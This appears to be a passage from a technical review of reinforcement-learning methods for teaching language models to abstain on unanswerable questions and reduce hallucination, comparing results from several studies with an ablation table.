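Average accuracy was 1.8 points lower than with ordinary RLVR for Llama, 1.0 points lower for Qwen and about the same for Mistral. The reward clearly changed the distribution of answers, not just a reported number. But ordinary RLVR had barely affected ECE, so here too the reward mainly repaired earlier miscalibration.

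The method also depends on having many possible wrong answers. In the two-answer example, if the model answers A with probability *q*, the average agreement reward is *q* when A is right and 1 − *q* when B is right. This equals the average reward for correctness, so the best policy is still to answer A every time.

### Unanswerable problems in the training data

Rewards for calibrated confidence don't by themselves make a model abstain. To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues mainly changed the data. They replaced a tenth of the training set with unanswerable problems, which OpenAI's o3-mini had created by altering competition problems. The model earned the reward on these only by answering "I don't know", while the reward for ordinary problems stayed the same.

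The refusal rate of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct rose from 8% after standard training to 85% on unanswerable word problems, and from 9% to 99% on unanswerable factual questions. Accuracy on five sets of solvable mathematics problems fell by up to seven points. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to refuse unsolvable mathematics problems until they made up 30% of the data.

These results show that the lack of unanswerable problems in the standard training data contributed to the loss of refusals. They don't show that the model learned to distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. All the solvable test problems were mathematical, so a model could have scored perfectly on the factual test by refusing every question.

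In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) changed both the data and the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 3B Instruct with SFT on 4,600 examples, then with GRPO on a mixture containing about 30% unanswerable questions. On those questions, "I don't know" earned 0.3, plus 0.7 if the model correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. Removing one component at a time helps separate each one's effect.

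| Version | Right, answerable questions | "I don't know", answerable | "I don't know", unanswerable | Explained what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No reward for the explanation | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

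The training data had by far the largest effect on abstention. Without unanswerable questions in the data, the model almost never abstained, but it was ten points more accurate on answerable ones. With the data fixed, the penalty for needless abstention shifted the balance between answering and abstaining, and the reward for explanations made a smaller difference.

This reward trains a model to recognise unanswerable questions, but not to admit when it doesn't know the answer to an answerable one. On an answerable question, a wild guess scores at least 0 and "I don't know" scores −1, so the incentive to guess is even stronger than in ordinary RLVR.

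### Rewards for abstaining and for true steps

TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, changes the reward without needing unanswerable questions. It gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models and three sets of factual questions. After TruthRL training, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions and got 16% of those answers wrong. On PopQA, it answered 20% of the questions and got 29% of those answers wrong.

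If abstaining earns a reward of *r*, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. Zhang and colleagues tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. Yet the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three rewards in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, the shares were 74%, 73% and 73%. Rewarding abstention produces a model that abstains, but not according to the threshold the reward implies.

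They then trained the same models only for accuracy. After training, they used a probe to estimate confidence and withheld the least confident answers. When this system answered as many questions as TruthRL with *r* = 0, 26.0% of its answers were wrong on average, compared with 26.9% for TruthRL. For the starting models, which had none of this training, withholding answers left 31.5% wrong. Most of TruthRL's advantage over the starting models therefore came from better answers, not from better choices about when to abstain. Accuracy training often made the models' own confidence scores worse at ranking answers, especially in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but a newly fitted probe largely avoided the problem.

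Li and Ng reward true statements in the reasoning as well as a correct final answer. They use a language model to compare each sentence with a reference text and score it 1 if the text supports it, −1 if the text contradicts it and 0 otherwise. They add the average score to the reward for the answer. They can also reverse the sign of the advantage for individual sentences. For example, if a response has an advantage of −0.8 but contains a supported sentence, the tokens of that sentence get +0.8.

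The method reportedly reduces hallucinations and improves mathematical reasoning in versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It changes the objective, but it also requires factual questions with reference texts, which ordinary mathematics training lacks. The relevant control is therefore GRPO on the same questions with only the answer reward.

Li and Ng argue that these sentence scores help a model unlearn a wrong answer it gives confidently, because its reasoning still provides a training signal. This works only if the samples differ in how well the reference text supports them. If every sample repeats the same false reasoning, the advantages are all zero, so reversing their signs has no effect.
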